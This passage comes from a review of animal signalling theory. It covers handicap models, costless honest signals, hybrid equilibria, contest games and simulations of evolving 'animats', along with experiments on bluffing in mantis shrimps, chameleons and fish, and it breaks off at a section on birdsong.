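Most real signals vary in strength. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, allowed for this in a model of courtship. Each male has a quality q, which females can't see, and a level of advertising a, which they can. A female uses a male's advertising to estimate his quality, and she loses fitness if her estimate p is wrong. Males evolve a rule for how much to advertise at each quality, and females evolve a rule for estimating quality from advertising.

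Grafen wrote a male's fitness as w(a, p, q). Let w₁ be the effect on his fitness of slightly more advertising, which is negative, and w₂ the effect of a slightly higher estimate, which is positive. The crucial assumption is that

w₁/w₂ is strictly increasing in q

The ratio is negative, so an increase brings it closer to zero. A better male therefore loses less fitness by advertising for each unit of fitness he gains from a higher estimate.

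Under these assumptions, Grafen proved that there is an ESS in which better males advertise more and females judge every male correctly. He also proved a converse, that at any ESS where better males advertise more and males benefit from higher estimates, females judge correctly, extra advertising lowers a male's fitness, and the ratio condition holds. Grafen thought this vindicated Zahavi and concluded that any character that signals quality must be a handicap.

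One of his examples shows how large the handicap can be. A male's fitness is

w = p^r·q^a

where q is his chance of surviving if he advertises at the minimum level, a = 1. Advertising more raises the exponent and so lowers his chance of surviving. The factor p^r represents his number of mates, and a larger r means that females are choosier. If the worst male has quality q₀, the stable level of advertising is

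A(q) = 1 − r·ln(ln q / ln q₀)

With r = 3 and q₀ = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| Chance of surviving with minimum advertising | Stable level of advertising | Chance of surviving at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 0.085 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.21 |

The best male here gives up about three-quarters of his chance of surviving, which leaves him barely more likely to survive than the worst. If the middling male bluffs by advertising at 6.9, females mistake him for the best and he gets eight times as many mates, but his chance of surviving falls from 8.5% to under 0.2%. His fitness drops to about a sixth of what it would be if he signalled honestly.

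Grafen also found that the general level of advertising depends on the quality of the worst males. Each male has to advertise enough that the male just below him in quality wouldn't gain by imitating him, so males at the top advertise more when the range of quality extends further down. As the lowest quality, q₀, approaches zero, advertising rises without limit.

### Honest signals that cost nothing

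The middling male stays honest because of what a bluff would do to him. What the best male gives up is a separate matter, and simpler games show that it can be nothing at all. Hurd (1995), in *Communication in Discrete Action–Response Games*, analysed the game at the start of this section for the case where the response is worth the same amount, V, to both types. The condition for honesty is then

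C_W > V > C_S

This requires the signal to cost the weak sender more than V, but an honest weak sender never makes it. The strong sender does make it, and C_S only has to be less than V. It can be zero, or even negative, which would mean that the sender benefits from the display whether or not anyone responds. Hurd concluded that stable communication doesn't need costly signals, even on average. (Magnus Enquist had already described honest threats with no production cost in 1985.)

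In 1997, Bullock, in *An exploration of signalling behaviour by both analytic and simulation means*, extended Hurd's game by letting the value of the response differ between types, which gives the general condition derived above. He used it to argue that Zahavi's requirements are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. These cases illustrate Hurd's and Bullock's points:

| Worth of retreat (strong, weak) | Cost of threat (strong, weak) | Net gain from threatening (strong, weak) | Who threatens, if rivals retreat |
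|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 0, 12 | 10, −2 | Strong senders only |
| 10, 10 | −2, 12 | 12, −2 | Strong senders only |
| 10, 10 | 12, 14 | −2, −4 | Neither |
| 10, 3 | 6, 4 | 4, −1 | Strong senders only |
| 10, 20 | 4, 12 | 6, 8 | Both |

Zahavi's requirements are neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. Threats are honest even when they cost a strong sender more than a weak one (6 versus 4). A weak sender that values its opponent's retreat at 20 will bluff even though the threat costs it three times what it costs a strong sender.

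Bullock made the same point about Grafen's model. Let w₁₃ measure how much less a little extra advertising harms better males, and w₂₃ how much more a slightly higher estimate is worth to them. Grafen's ratio condition is then equivalent to

w₁₃ + w₂₃·|w₁/w₂| > 0

Zahavi's claim that advertising harms worse males more means that w₁₃ is positive. If better males gain more from a high estimate of their quality, the whole expression can be positive even when w₁₃ is not. If they gain less, a positive w₁₃ may not be enough to make the whole expression positive.

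Bullock derived this from Grafen's condition, so the theorem still holds. Grafen weighs costs against benefits in his mathematics but mentions only the costs in his verbal summary. He had argued that in many real cases better animals gain at least as much from a favourable response as worse ones do, so a difference in costs would be enough to keep signals honest. Bullock pointed to begging chicks as a possible exception, because the hungriest chick may gain the most from being fed.

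### Which outcome evolves

Evolution can stop at an ESS, but a population may never reach one, so Bullock also simulated his game. He placed one sender and one receiver in each cell of a 25-by-25 grid and let their strategies evolve for 500 generations. One signal was free and the other costly. He tried 576 pairs of costs, with the response worth more to strong senders, more to weak senders, or the same to both.

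Populations that began honest, with receivers that believed the signal, stayed honest in every run where the honesty condition held. Populations that began with random strategies often failed to become honest when the response was worth more to strong senders, even though honesty would have been stable. Instead, most senders used only the free signal, and most receivers responded to that signal and not to the costly one. A fluctuating minority of weak senders used the costly signal to exploit receivers that responded to everything.

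Bluffing and honesty could also coexist, which happened when both types of sender could bear the cost of the signal but strong senders gained more from it overall. Most receivers believed the signal, and the numbers of honest senders and bluffers kept rising and falling. An analysis that looks only for a fixed ESS would miss this outcome.

Bullock's later game, described earlier, suggests another reason why real displays are often extravagant. Noble and colleagues report that populations that began silent or random seldom reached the honest equilibrium when the benefits of a response rose only slightly faster with quality than the costs of advertising did. They reached it easily when the benefits rose much faster, and the signals at that equilibrium were also much larger. Extravagant displays may therefore be common because they evolve more readily, rather than because honesty depends on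 them.

### The arms race

John Krebs and Richard Dawkins explained extravagant signals differently. In 1984 they predicted that when interests conflict, senders will evolve to manipulate receivers and receivers will evolve to resist. A dog that bares its teeth to scare off a rival might later have to growl and bristle as well, because rivals have grown sceptical. When both sides gain from communicating, Krebs and Dawkins expected signals to evolve to take as little effort as possible, like "conspiratorial whispers".

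Noble (1999), in *Cooperation, Conflict and the Evolution of Communication*, tested this with the kind of signalling game described earlier, in which only the sender knows whether food, for example, is present. This hidden state is high or low with equal probability. Sending a signal costs the sender C_S and responding costs the receiver C_R. If the receiver responds when the state is high, the sender gets P_S and the receiver gets P_R, either of which can be negative. If the state is low, a response brings neither of them anything. Signalling only in the high state and responding only to signals is an ESS if

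P_S > C_S > 0 and P_R > C_R > 0

Noble's simulations covered every pair of whole-number payoffs from −5 to 5, with both costs set at 1 and 25 runs for each pair. Communication became established only where both sides stood to gain.

Even shared interests did not guarantee communication. When P_R was more than 2, populations that began without signals stayed without them. The state is high only half the time, so receivers that always respond average P_R/2 − 1, which is positive when P_R is more than 2. Receivers therefore gained by responding every time, and senders had no reason to signal. With threats, this would be like a population with so many dangerous rivals that animals retreat from everyone.

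When Noble let signals vary in strength, their cost depended on how much the receiver gained. With the sender's payoff, P_S, fixed at 5, signals were most costly when the receiver's payoff, P_R, was about 1, barely enough to offset the cost of responding. Receivers with so little to gain were harder to persuade, and senders, who had a lot to gain, made the extra effort. As P_R rose, signals became less costly and receivers responded to weaker ones.

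This resembles the arms race that Krebs and Dawkins described, but it took place where both sides stood to gain or break even. Noble said that, strictly speaking, his results neither supported nor contradicted their prediction, because outright conflict produced no lasting signals to measure. At the boundary, with P_S at 5 and P_R at 0, communication appeared and collapsed repeatedly. Costly exploitation did evolve in the variants described earlier, where receivers had another reason to stay responsive or evolved more slowly than senders, so an arms race seems to need something that keeps receivers responding.

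In Noble's food-call simulation, the receiver's response in the low state made no difference to the sender, whereas a weak animal making a threat wants its rival to retreat. Noble also modelled this kind of conflict by rewarding senders for every response, whatever the state, and communication almost completely broke down. When he made signals cost five times as much in the low state, most of the communication returned. This supports the honesty condition in a simulation where nothing forced receivers to listen.

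### Partly honest populations

The honesty condition doesn't determine what happens when a threat costs something but too little to deter weak senders. Suppose a threat costs everyone 4, and a rival's retreat is worth 10 to a strong sender and 8 to a weak one. If rivals always retreated from threats, weak senders would gain 4 by bluffing, so full honesty is impossible.

Suppose also that a third of senders are strong, and that a rival gains as much by retreating from a strong sender as it loses by retreating from a weak one. The following mixture is then an equilibrium:

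- all strong senders and half of the weak ones threaten;
- rivals retreat from half of the threats, and never from a silent sender.

A weak sender gets 8 × ½ − 4 = 0 on average by bluffing, the same as by staying silent. A strong sender gets 10 × ½ − 4 = 1 on average by threatening, so it always threatens. Half of all threats come from strong senders, so rivals do equally well on average by retreating or standing their ground. The threat removes about 27% of a rival's uncertainty, according to the reliability measure from the previous section.

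When bluffing becomes more common, rivals do better to stand their ground, so bluffing stops being worthwhile and becomes rarer. Rivals then do better to retreat, which lets bluffing spread again, and the population tends to cycle around the equilibrium.

If the cost of a threat falls from 4 to 2, rivals retreat from only a quarter of threats, because that rate now makes a weak sender indifferent to bluffing. The proportion of weak senders that bluff stays at one half, because it depends on what rivals gain and lose by retreating, not on the cost of the threat.

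Game theorists call this a hybrid equilibrium. In *Between cheap and costly signals*, Bergstrom, Zollman and Huttegger (2013) argued that it explains partly honest communication at least as plausibly as the traditional theory of costly signals explains full honesty. They were responding to two problems with that theory. Bergstrom and a colleague had found in 1997 that full honesty can require such high costs that, as Quanta Magazine (2013) puts it, both sides would be better off if the signal had never evolved. It was also unclear how a population could reach full honesty.

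Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, compared how often full honesty and the hybrid equilibrium evolve in a game that Maynard Smith devised to illustrate the handicap principle. A child is needy or healthy and can send a costly signal to its parent, which then decides whether to give up some food. Kane and Zollman generated 1,000 versions of the game in which full honesty was stable, and started each from 1,000 random populations. In almost half of the versions, hardly any populations became honest. In a matching set of games with less costly signals, the hybrid equilibrium evolved much more often.

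They then gave the child two signals, one costly enough to sustain full honesty and one less costly. In the vast majority of versions, populations were more likely to end up partly honest with the less costly signal than fully honest with the costlier one. This partly honest outcome, the hybrid equilibrium, became hard to reach only when the less costly signal cost almost nothing.

Other games give similar results. In *The Dynamics of Costly Signaling*, Elliott Wagner studied Michael Spence's model of education, in which job applicants reveal their ability through costly schooling. Fully honest outcomes seldom emerged, and partly honest mixtures were much more important. Kane and Zollman also mention a model of animal contests in which honest and dishonest signals coexist. A contest between animals is closer to the case of threats than a parent feeding its own child is.

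Their simulations left out mutation and chance, and every signal was either on or off. In 2015 it was not known whether similar mixtures exist when signals vary continuously. Evidence from nature is only beginning to appear. *Partial honesty in a hummingbird polymorphism*, by Falk, Bergstrom and colleagues, presents a hummingbird with more than one physical form as an example of a hybrid equilibrium.

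### Costs or trade-offs?

Nobody in this literature now defends Zahavi's claim in its full generality, but researchers still disagree about what should replace it. The biologist Szabolcs Számadó and his colleagues want to abandon the language of handicaps. In *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023) argued that what an honest sender gives up at equilibrium doesn't keep the system stable. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) built a general theory on this argument in *A general signalling theory* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2026 volume).

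They define a trade-off as a relationship in which one thing can't increase without another decreasing. In Grafen's example, more advertising brings a male more mates but lowers his chance of surviving. Each male advertises at the level where his number of mates multiplied by his chance of surviving is greatest, and that level is higher for better males. On this view, Grafen misinterpreted his own model. His males waste nothing, because each uses what he has as efficiently as possible, and the middling male stays honest because a bluff would lose him more in survival than it gained him in mates.

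The theory also predicts when signals will be dishonest. If good and poor senders face the same trade-off, they will make the same signal, however costly it is. Számadó and colleagues give the example of an edible butterfly that faces the same trade-off as a toxic species in growing that species' wing pattern. They also expect animals close to death to signal more strongly than their condition warrants, because they have little future to lose.

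Chisausky and colleagues accept most of the mathematics but think that rejecting the handicap principle altogether goes too far. Signals in Grafen's model greatly reduce males' survival because he assumed that survival equals quality raised to the power of the signal. If the cost curve stayed flat up to the honest level and then rose steeply, honest signals would have almost no cost and bluffing would still fail. They regard costly and nearly cost-free honest signals as two ends of a continuum. "Handicap" still describes the costly end, and only fieldwork can show how many real signals lie there. Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) likewise derive both kinds of signal from a single theory, in which the outcome depends on what the trait was like before it became a signal.

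Much of this disagreement is about words. Both sides believe that bluffing fails when the bluffer would lose more than it would gain, and both reject the idea that honest senders must visibly suffer.

Researchers differ over how to generalise the condition for honest signalling. Számadó and colleagues say that honest high-quality senders get a better "exchange rate" between investment and fitness. Chisausky and colleagues give a counterexample in which a hungry chick finds begging harder than a well-fed one but gains more from being fed. Under their formulas, the hungry chick's best signal has a strength of about 5.7 and the well-fed chick's about 2.6, so the signals are honest. Yet the hungry chick gains only 1.1 times what it puts into begging, while the well-fed chick gains 3.8 times. Honesty requires only that different senders do best with different signals.

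Számadó and colleagues also claim that a difference in trade-offs is both necessary and sufficient for honesty when interests conflict. This seems too strong for signals that are either on or off. In the hybrid equilibrium example, strong senders valued the retreat at 10 and weak senders valued it at 8, so their trade-offs differed, but not by enough to stop the weak from bluffing.

If the trade-off view is right and the penalty falls on bluffs that honest animals never attempt, measuring how much energy honest animals spend can't reveal what keeps them honest. A researcher has to find or create a bluffer and see what happens to it. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, could do this because their subjects were people playing a game. They varied whether an honest signal left the player worse off, no different or better off. Players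 were honest in all three cases as long as good and poor senders faced suitably different trade-offs.

*Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* provides a similar example, simulating microbes that coordinate by releasing a chemical. Cooperating cells produce a baseline amount of it without penalty, while liars incur a penalty for making it. Liars appeared only when the penalties for signalling and responding were both very small, and even then they were extremely rare.

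Complete honesty may be too much to expect. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* concluded in 1993 that it would almost never occur.

### What the games imply for the animats

The honesty condition supports de Bourcier and Wheeler's central result, that the heaviest bluffers died out when each unit of threat used 0.2 units of energy instead of 0.002. When threats used much more energy than that, every animat died. Both types of sender would probably have done best to stay silent at that level, as in the case with costs of 12 and 14, but the animats in the first experiment could not stay silent.

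Their appeal to the handicap principle is weaker. It relied on a given threat taking a larger share of a weak animat's energy. Bullock pointed out the flaw in this kind of reasoning, which applies equally to the reward. A threat takes five times as large a share from an animat with 200 units of energy as from one with 1,000, but a particle of food also adds five times as large a share (22.5% against 4.5%). The difference in energy therefore gives the weaker animat no extra reason to be honest.

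Another mismatch is that threats were hardest to send for animats short of energy, but were supposed to reveal the sender's aggression. A calm animat and an aggressive one used the same energy to send a signal of 200. In the game's terms, C_S and C_W were equal, so full honesty would have required a rival's retreat to be worth different amounts to calm and aggressive animats. Aggressive animats may have gained more from a retreat, since they advanced more often and so ran a greater risk of fights, but de Bourcier and Wheeler did not measure this.

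The moderate bluffing that survived when signals had a high cost resembles partial honesty, but in the first experiment it can't have been a hybrid equilibrium. That equilibrium requires receivers to respond less as bluffs become more common, and these receivers couldn't adjust their response. Receivers in the second experiment could, but they gave threats extra weight when the cost was low, whereas in a hybrid equilibrium low-cost threats make rivals retreat less often. This again suggests that receivers heeded bluffs out of caution.

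Bullock's and Noble's runs also cast doubt on de Bourcier and Wheeler's inference that bluffers could have invaded an honest population when threats used little energy. De Bourcier and Wheeler began all their runs with random strategies, but in Bullock's game the same costs and benefits could preserve honesty in a population that began honest and yet fail to produce it from a random start. Bluffers probably would have invaded when receivers had to retreat and threats used almost no energy. The result for threats that used a lot of energy is less certain, and runs that began with honest animats could have shown whether a small amount of bluffing would still have spread.

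## When receivers call the bluff

A threat that takes little energy to make can still be dangerous if the rival doesn't leave. Magnus Enquist showed in 1985 that this danger alone can keep a signal honest even when making it takes no energy.

In Enquist's game, two animals compete for something they can't divide. Half of all animals are strong and half are weak, and a strong one always beats a weak one. Each animal knows its own strength but can't see its rival's. Both choose between two free signals, A and B, at the same moment. Each then sees the other's signal and flees, attacks at once, or waits and attacks only if its rival stays. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, sets out Enquist's honest strategy:

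- A strong animal shows A. It attacks a rival that also shows A, but gives one that shows B the chance to leave.
- A weak animal shows B. It flees from a rival that shows A and fights one that shows B.

Evenly matched animals therefore fight, and weak ones give way to strong ones. A bluffer is a weak animal that shows A. Let v be the value of the prize, c the cost of an escalated fight between equals, and d the cost to a weak animal when a strong one attacks it. In an otherwise honest population, a weak animal can expect:

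| | Against a weak rival | Against a strong rival |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Fights an equal: 0.5v − c | Flees: 0 |
| Bluffing | Rival flees: v | Rival attacks: −d |

Weak and strong rivals are equally common, so honesty does better if

0.5v − c > v − d

Suppose v is 10 and c is 2, which makes the left side 3. Bluffing can't spread if d is 8, because the right side is then 2, but it can if d is 6, which makes the right side 4. The two sides are equal when d is 7, so to stop bluffing from spreading, a strong rival's attack has to cost a bluffer more than half the prize plus the cost of an even fight.

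This threshold depends on how often a bluffer meets a strong animal. If only a quarter of animals were strong, a bluffer would meet three weak rivals for every strong one, and d would have to exceed 21.

In Enquist's game, a strong animal attacks a rival that shows A because it expects to fight an equal, which gives it an average of 3 with these numbers. No animal in the game is trying to punish liars. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* presents a model in which agents do punish those that have just deceived them, and the result is similar. Signals are generally reliable if the punishment is harsh enough, but otherwise deception persists.

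Enquist's result also requires that a bluffer can't escape unharmed. If it always could, d would be 0 and bluffing would do better whatever the other values were. Peter Hurd defended the assumption for contests over small prizes, such as a few seeds at a bird feeder, where a single fast peck can land before the loser gets away and can matter as much as the food.

Peter Caryl, who had reviewed the evidence on bird threats, criticised Enquist's method in a 1987 workshop paper on what he called the gulf between theory and biology. He argued that the same game, properly reconsidered, led to the opposite conclusion.

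### Does the honest outcome evolve?

When Enquist's condition fails, bluffing spreads but doesn't necessarily replace honesty. Suppose d is 6 and that when two bluffers meet, both run and each gets the prize half the time. If honesty and this kind of bluffing are the only options, bluffing does better than honesty until half of the weak animals bluff.

The mixture is fragile, though, because a bluffer that stood its ground against other threats would take the prize from bluffers that ran. It would lose little by staying, since running doesn't save it from a strong attacker. Which strategies evolve may therefore depend on which alternatives a model includes, and this is partly why researchers who simulated Enquist's game have disagreed.

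Számadó proposed in 2000 that honest and bluffing animals could coexist in this game. He and Szalai later simulated it with eight strategies and about 10,000 combinations of costs and benefits, and found several stable mixtures. Hamblin and Hurd included all 324 possible strategies but tried only 12 combinations of costs and benefits. They found no signalling when they started from random or nearly random populations. Helgesen and colleagues agreed with Hamblin and Hurd, and criticised Számadó for leaving out most of the strategies.

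Számadó reran the simulations in 2017 with the full set of strategies and both sides' versions of the pay-offs. Honesty evolved readily, as did mixtures of honesty and bluffing. Both evolved more often when the population began with eight strategies than with a random assortment, even though any strategy could appear by mutation. The starting population and the costs and benefits affected the outcome most.

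Similarly, Bullock found that honesty was easier to preserve than to establish in his own signalling game. If signals do not appear in a randomly started simulation, that is therefore weak evidence that they would be unstable.

### When weak animals use the costly signal

In *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?*, Hurd (1997) added a production cost for showing A to Enquist's game. Hurd found that strong animals would stop using A unless the cost was small, although the handicap principle suggests that the cost would make A a better sign of strength.

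A strong animal can show B instead and attack whatever its rival does. Hurd called this the Trojan strategy. The animal wins the same prizes as it would by signalling honestly, but it has to fight weak rivals that an honest threat would have driven away. These fights do it little harm because it always wins them. If a strong animal loses 1 unit in beating a weak rival, and half of its rivals are weak, showing A saves it only 0.5 units on average. It won't show A if the signal uses up more than that.

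At higher costs, the signals can swap meanings, so that weak animals use the costly signal to admit weakness and strong animals use the free one. This is stable while the cost is below (d − c − 0.5v)/2, provided that honest weak animals still gain something from taking part. With v at 10, c at 2 and d at 9, a sign of weakness can cost up to 1, twice the limit for a sign of strength.

Weak animals gain more from being believed because it spares them fights they would lose. But the result would break down if the animals had a third signal that was free, because none would then use the costly one. It also assumes that both rivals value the prize equally and signal at the same time, as birds do when their plumage serves as a badge of status.

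In the games of the previous section, one animal signals and the other responds. Hurd argued that such games are strongly biased towards producing handicaps, and fit courtship better than fighting. De Bourcier and Wheeler's animats all signalled to one another at once, so Hurd's game is closer to their situation in this respect. If a threat that burdens the signaller is honest in a contest, we can't assume that the strong are the ones making it.

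### Why the strongest and the weakest might threaten

Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons also attributed honesty to the consequences of a failed threat, but they predicted that some bluffing would persist. They published their model in 1995 and explained it for general readers in *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998).

A resident defends a cavity against an intruder. The resident can threaten or not, and the intruder attacks or flees. Neither can see how strong the other is, and the stronger one wins any fight. A threat does the resident no harm if the intruder flees. But threatening leaves the resident more exposed, so if a stronger intruder attacks, the resident is hurt more badly than if it had not threatened.

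In the model, the stable outcome is for the strongest and weakest residents to threaten while those in between do not. The weakest threaten despite this danger, which we might expect to deter them most because almost every intruder is stronger than they are.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that a cavity is worth 10, an agent loses 2 in any fight, and a resident that threatens loses another 8 if a stronger intruder attacks. A threat drives off the weaker half of intruders, while every intruder attacks a resident that doesn't threaten.

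| Share of intruders weaker than the resident | Average result without a threat | Average result with a threat | Gain from threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 50% | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| 95% | 7.5 | 8.1 | +0.6 |

The middling resident would have beaten every intruder that its threat scares off, so the threat only saves it some fights, but it suffers the extra injury whenever one of the stronger half attacks. The weakest resident suffers that injury just as often, but it would have lost to nearly all of the intruders that its threat drives away. The strongest resident seldom meets an intruder that can hurt it.

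The example holds the intruders' behaviour fixed, but the full model lets it vary. Intruders there keep responding to threats because some come from residents that really are dangerous. In a University of Rochester press release, Adams compared the situation to draw poker, in which a player with a poor hand sometimes does best to raise the stakes.

Receiver-imposed costs play a less straightforward role in this model than in Enquist's game. They keep animals of middling strength honest but don't deter the weakest, because the weakest have the most to gain from being believed. Hurd objected that only the resident signals in this model, and that it can't be extended to contests in which both sides signal.

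### Noble's contests

In 1998, Jason Noble tried to settle these disagreements with a simulation of animal contests. Game-theoretic models usually allow one exchange of signals followed by one choice of action. Noble wanted something closer to a continuous encounter, and he gave his animats no special signals, so they could only watch each other move.

He based this on an idea from the study of animal behaviour. A dog has to bare its teeth before it can bite, so bared teeth warn a rival that a bite may follow. Many biologists think threat displays evolved from such movements. If so, a population of animats that could see each other preparing to attack might turn those preparations into threats.

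Two animats began each contest in the middle of a line running from flight at one end to attack at the other. At each time step, an animat could move up to a quarter of the way towards either end, so it needed at least four steps to attack or flee. An animat could threaten by advancing almost to the point of attack and staying there.

The winner of a contest received a prize of 100 units. At the start of each contest, the program gave each animat a random fighting ability between 5 and 15, and an attacking animat took that many units of energy from its opponent at every step. Advancing also used a little energy, about 1 unit per step near the point of attack, while retreating used none. An animat that lost more than 200 units was beaten, and if the contest was still undecided after 50 steps, neither animat got the prize.

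Each animat's neural network had five interconnected neurons. Its inputs were the animat's strength and position, its opponent's position, and a random number that allowed the animat to behave unpredictably. The connections could also evolve to give the animat a short memory. Each population had 100 animats, which fought 500 contests in every generation.

Noble compared these animats with two control groups. Animats in the blind group couldn't see their opponents' positions, so they couldn't communicate. Those in the "unfakeable" group could see their opponents' true strength. He ran all three versions with strengths spread evenly from 5 to 15, and again with every animat either weak (5) or strong (15). He ran each of the six conditions 10 times, with 5,000 generations per run, and analysed the last 1,000 generations of each.

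Most animats headed straight for one end of the line. Contests lasted about 10 steps on average, and fewer than 0.4% reached the time limit, so the animats did not hold threatening poses for long.

If the animats had exchanged honest, free signals and the weaker one had always left, each would have earned an average of 50 units per contest. Animats that could see true strength earned close to 60% of this when strengths varied evenly. Those that could see only movements lost units on average, and did significantly worse than those that could see true strength. The difference between the animats that saw only movements and the blind ones was only marginally statistically significant.

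With strengths spread evenly, 24.5% of contests between sighted animats ended in an all-out fight. The opponents' strengths differed by less than 2 in 41% of these fights, compared with an expected 36% of randomly chosen pairs. This small difference is weak evidence that unequal rivals used threats to avoid fighting, especially since blind animats fought about as often and their opponents were just as closely matched.

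Strong animats almost always opened by advancing, while weak ones varied between advancing and retreating. Noble regarded the weak animats' advances as attempted bluffs. Weaker animats won significantly more often than when their opponents could see their strength. But since they did about as well among blind animats, the bluffs seem to have had little effect.

The sighted animats' failure to respond was probably not due to a limitation of their neural networks. Animats in the unfakeable group retreated from stronger opponents and fought less, so the networks could evolve to use information about strength when it was reliable.

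Strong animals can also win without either side assessing the other. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams describe contests between male damselflies, whose strength depends on fat stored inside the body, where a rival can't see it. The fatter male won 86% of the time. This could happen if each male gave up after using a certain proportion of its fat, since the thinner one would reach that point first. In contests longer than 500 seconds, the loser's remaining fat explained 29% of the variation in duration, and the difference in fat between the males explained 14%. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams considered these figures inconclusive.

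### What did Noble's simulation rule out?

Noble concluded that his results did not support Enquist or Hurd, and suggested that Caryl's criticism might be the best explanation. But his contests may not have met Enquist's condition. Two equally strong animats that fought to the end would injure each other at the same rate, so each would lose about 200 units. With v at 100 and c at 200, the honest side of the condition comes to −150. A weak animat attacked by a strong one would also lose about 200 before the contest ended, so the bluffing side comes to −100, and bluffing does better.

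Actual losses in the simulation could be lower, because either animat could break off a fight. A bluffer that turned to run from the edge of attack would need about eight steps to get away, and a rival of strength 15 could take 120 units from it in that time. Honesty would then require animats to lose less than 70 units on average in evenly matched fights. Noble didn't report the average loss. Enquist never claimed that honest signals would evolve in every contest where threats take little effort, and Noble's results show that they don't.

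Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons's predictions were a little more accurate. Weak animats did bluff, but the strongest and weakest did not form two distinct groups of threateners, and the bluffs seemed to have no effect on receivers.

Because fights were no rarer than among blind animats, Noble also concluded that Wheeler and de Bourcier's "rather specific simulation" did not generalise to his contests. That is correct as far as it goes, but the two simulations differed in several ways that could each explain the result:

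- **Receivers.** Wheeler and de Bourcier built in the retreat from threats, while Noble's animats could evolve to ignore them.
- **Encounters.** Noble's animats met in pairs, so a threat reached one rival. In Wheeler and de Bourcier's world, it could drive back several at once.
- **Information.** Noble looked for signals of fighting ability, while Wheeler and de Bourcier's animats signalled how aggressive they were.
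- **Production cost.** Noble's most expensive threat used about 1% of the value of the prize at each step. At the higher price in de Bourcier and Wheeler's later experiments, an accurate signal at the starting level of aggression used almost half the energy in a particle of food at each step.

The difference in production cost is a particular problem for Noble's conclusion. Threatening throughout a contest of average length would have used only about 10 units, whether the animat was weak or strong, and might have won it 100. By the honesty condition in the previous section, that is far too little to stop weak animats from bluffing. A simulation with such a low production cost can't show whether displays with a high one would have been honest.

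Noble could have distinguished between these explanations by changing one feature at a time. If he had made his animats retreat from advancing opponents, as Wheeler and de Bourcier's animats did, bluffs should have become much more successful. He could also have tested the effect of production costs by raising the energy used by advancing while leaving receivers free to evolve.

### Bluffing with a soft shell

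The mantis shrimps that inspired Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons's model provide some of the clearest evidence of bluffing within a species. Adams studied *Gonodactylus bredini* in Panama and watched hundreds of confrontations. Newly moulted residents, which can't fight, threaten more often than residents with hard shells, and their threats often succeed.

A. Sunjian's *Deception in Stomatopods*, a summary of the research for enthusiasts, describes the experiments, in which researchers put a resident in a tank with a single cavity and then introduced an intruder. The intruder immediately tried to take over the cavity. Some residents had just moulted, and others were hard-shelled controls. Newly moulted residents that didn't threaten were much more likely to be injured and evicted than those that did.

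However, the residents bluffed more often against intruders of their own size or smaller, and commonly abandoned the cavity to much larger ones. Part of the threateners' success may therefore be due to their choice of opponents. This also complicates the match with the model, in which a resident knows nothing about its opponent. Real shrimps can see a rival's size, though not whether its shell is soft.

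*Communication and Combat* describes an experiment that measured how hard mantis shrimps could strike and then staged contests between rivals of similar size. Displays did not reveal striking force, and 33 of the 34 contests involved striking. The rivals mostly hit each other's armoured tailplates, and the sequence of blows suggested that they were finding out which was stronger. A receiver that doubts a threat may be able to test it this way without risking an all-out fight. That would make bluffing harder to sustain than in a model where the only choices are to attack or flee.

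### Painted chameleons

Male veiled chameleons turn bright when they are aggressive and dark when they give in. These colour changes probably use little energy, so Ligon (2015) suspected that attacks by rivals kept the signals honest. In *Chameleon Color Change Communicates Conquest and Capitulation*, Ligon used paint to create dishonest signallers.

Ligon used 36 male chameleons and painted 27 of them. Each painted male took part in two contests, one in bright colours and one in dark, against unfamiliar, unpainted males of similar size. The paints largely matched natural chameleon colours as other chameleons would see them. Ligon anaesthetised the males to paint them and gave each at least a day to recover. A contest lasted 10 minutes, or until the loser had retreated twice.

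Ligon analysed the 27 of 54 contests that had a clear winner and loser. He counted a painted male as dishonest if it was bright but did not approach its rival, or dark but did. Rivals were more likely to approach and attack these males than males whose colour and behaviour matched.

The result for approaches is the strongest. Paint, behaviour and the combination of the two accounted for 68% of the variation in whether the unpainted rival approached, but only about 1% of the variation in whether it attacked. Total aggression also seemed to depend on the mismatch, but this effect disappeared when Ligon left out one unusually violent contest.

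The target in that contest was a dark male that had approached its rival, so the most severe attack in the experiment fell on an animal that had understated its aggression, not on a bluffer. Ligon could also choose a male's colour but not its behaviour, so bright males that hung back might have differed from bold ones in other ways that invited attack, such as posture or condition. The experiment suggests that rivals respond to a mismatch between colour and behaviour, but it is less clear that their response makes bluffing a losing strategy.

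A similar experiment on cooperative fish showed more clearly that receivers are more aggressive toward animals whose signals are wrong in either direction. These fish have a facial stripe that can darken or fade, and the researchers altered it artificially. According to *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, fish with darkened stripes received 2.6 times as much aggression as controls, and those with lightened stripes received 1.5 times as much.

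In Enquist's game, by contrast, a weak animal that signals strength suffers because strong animals attack it as an equal, just as they would attack an animal that signalled strength honestly. In the chameleons and fish, receivers seem to have noticed that something was wrong. To do that, they need a second source of information to compare with the signal, such as the rival's behaviour, and De Bourcier and Wheeler's animats had none.

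*A Mismatch between the Perceived Fighting Signal and Fighting Ability* notes that experiments of this kind are scarce. *Dialogues in colour and behaviour*, a 2025 study of lizards, offers indirect evidence. In contests between males of similar size, opponents tended to match in the intensity of their displays and the contrast of the yellow on their backs. An exaggerated display may therefore provoke a stronger response instead of a retreat. But the researchers didn't create bluffers, so we don't know what would happen to a weak male that displayed too intensely.

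### How well does birdsong predict attack?

If receivers sometimes attack bluffers, at least some threats that take little effort to produce should be reliable. Birdsong is a good way to test this, because researchers can provoke a territorial male and see whether it attacks. Van Staaden and colleagues review three such experiments.

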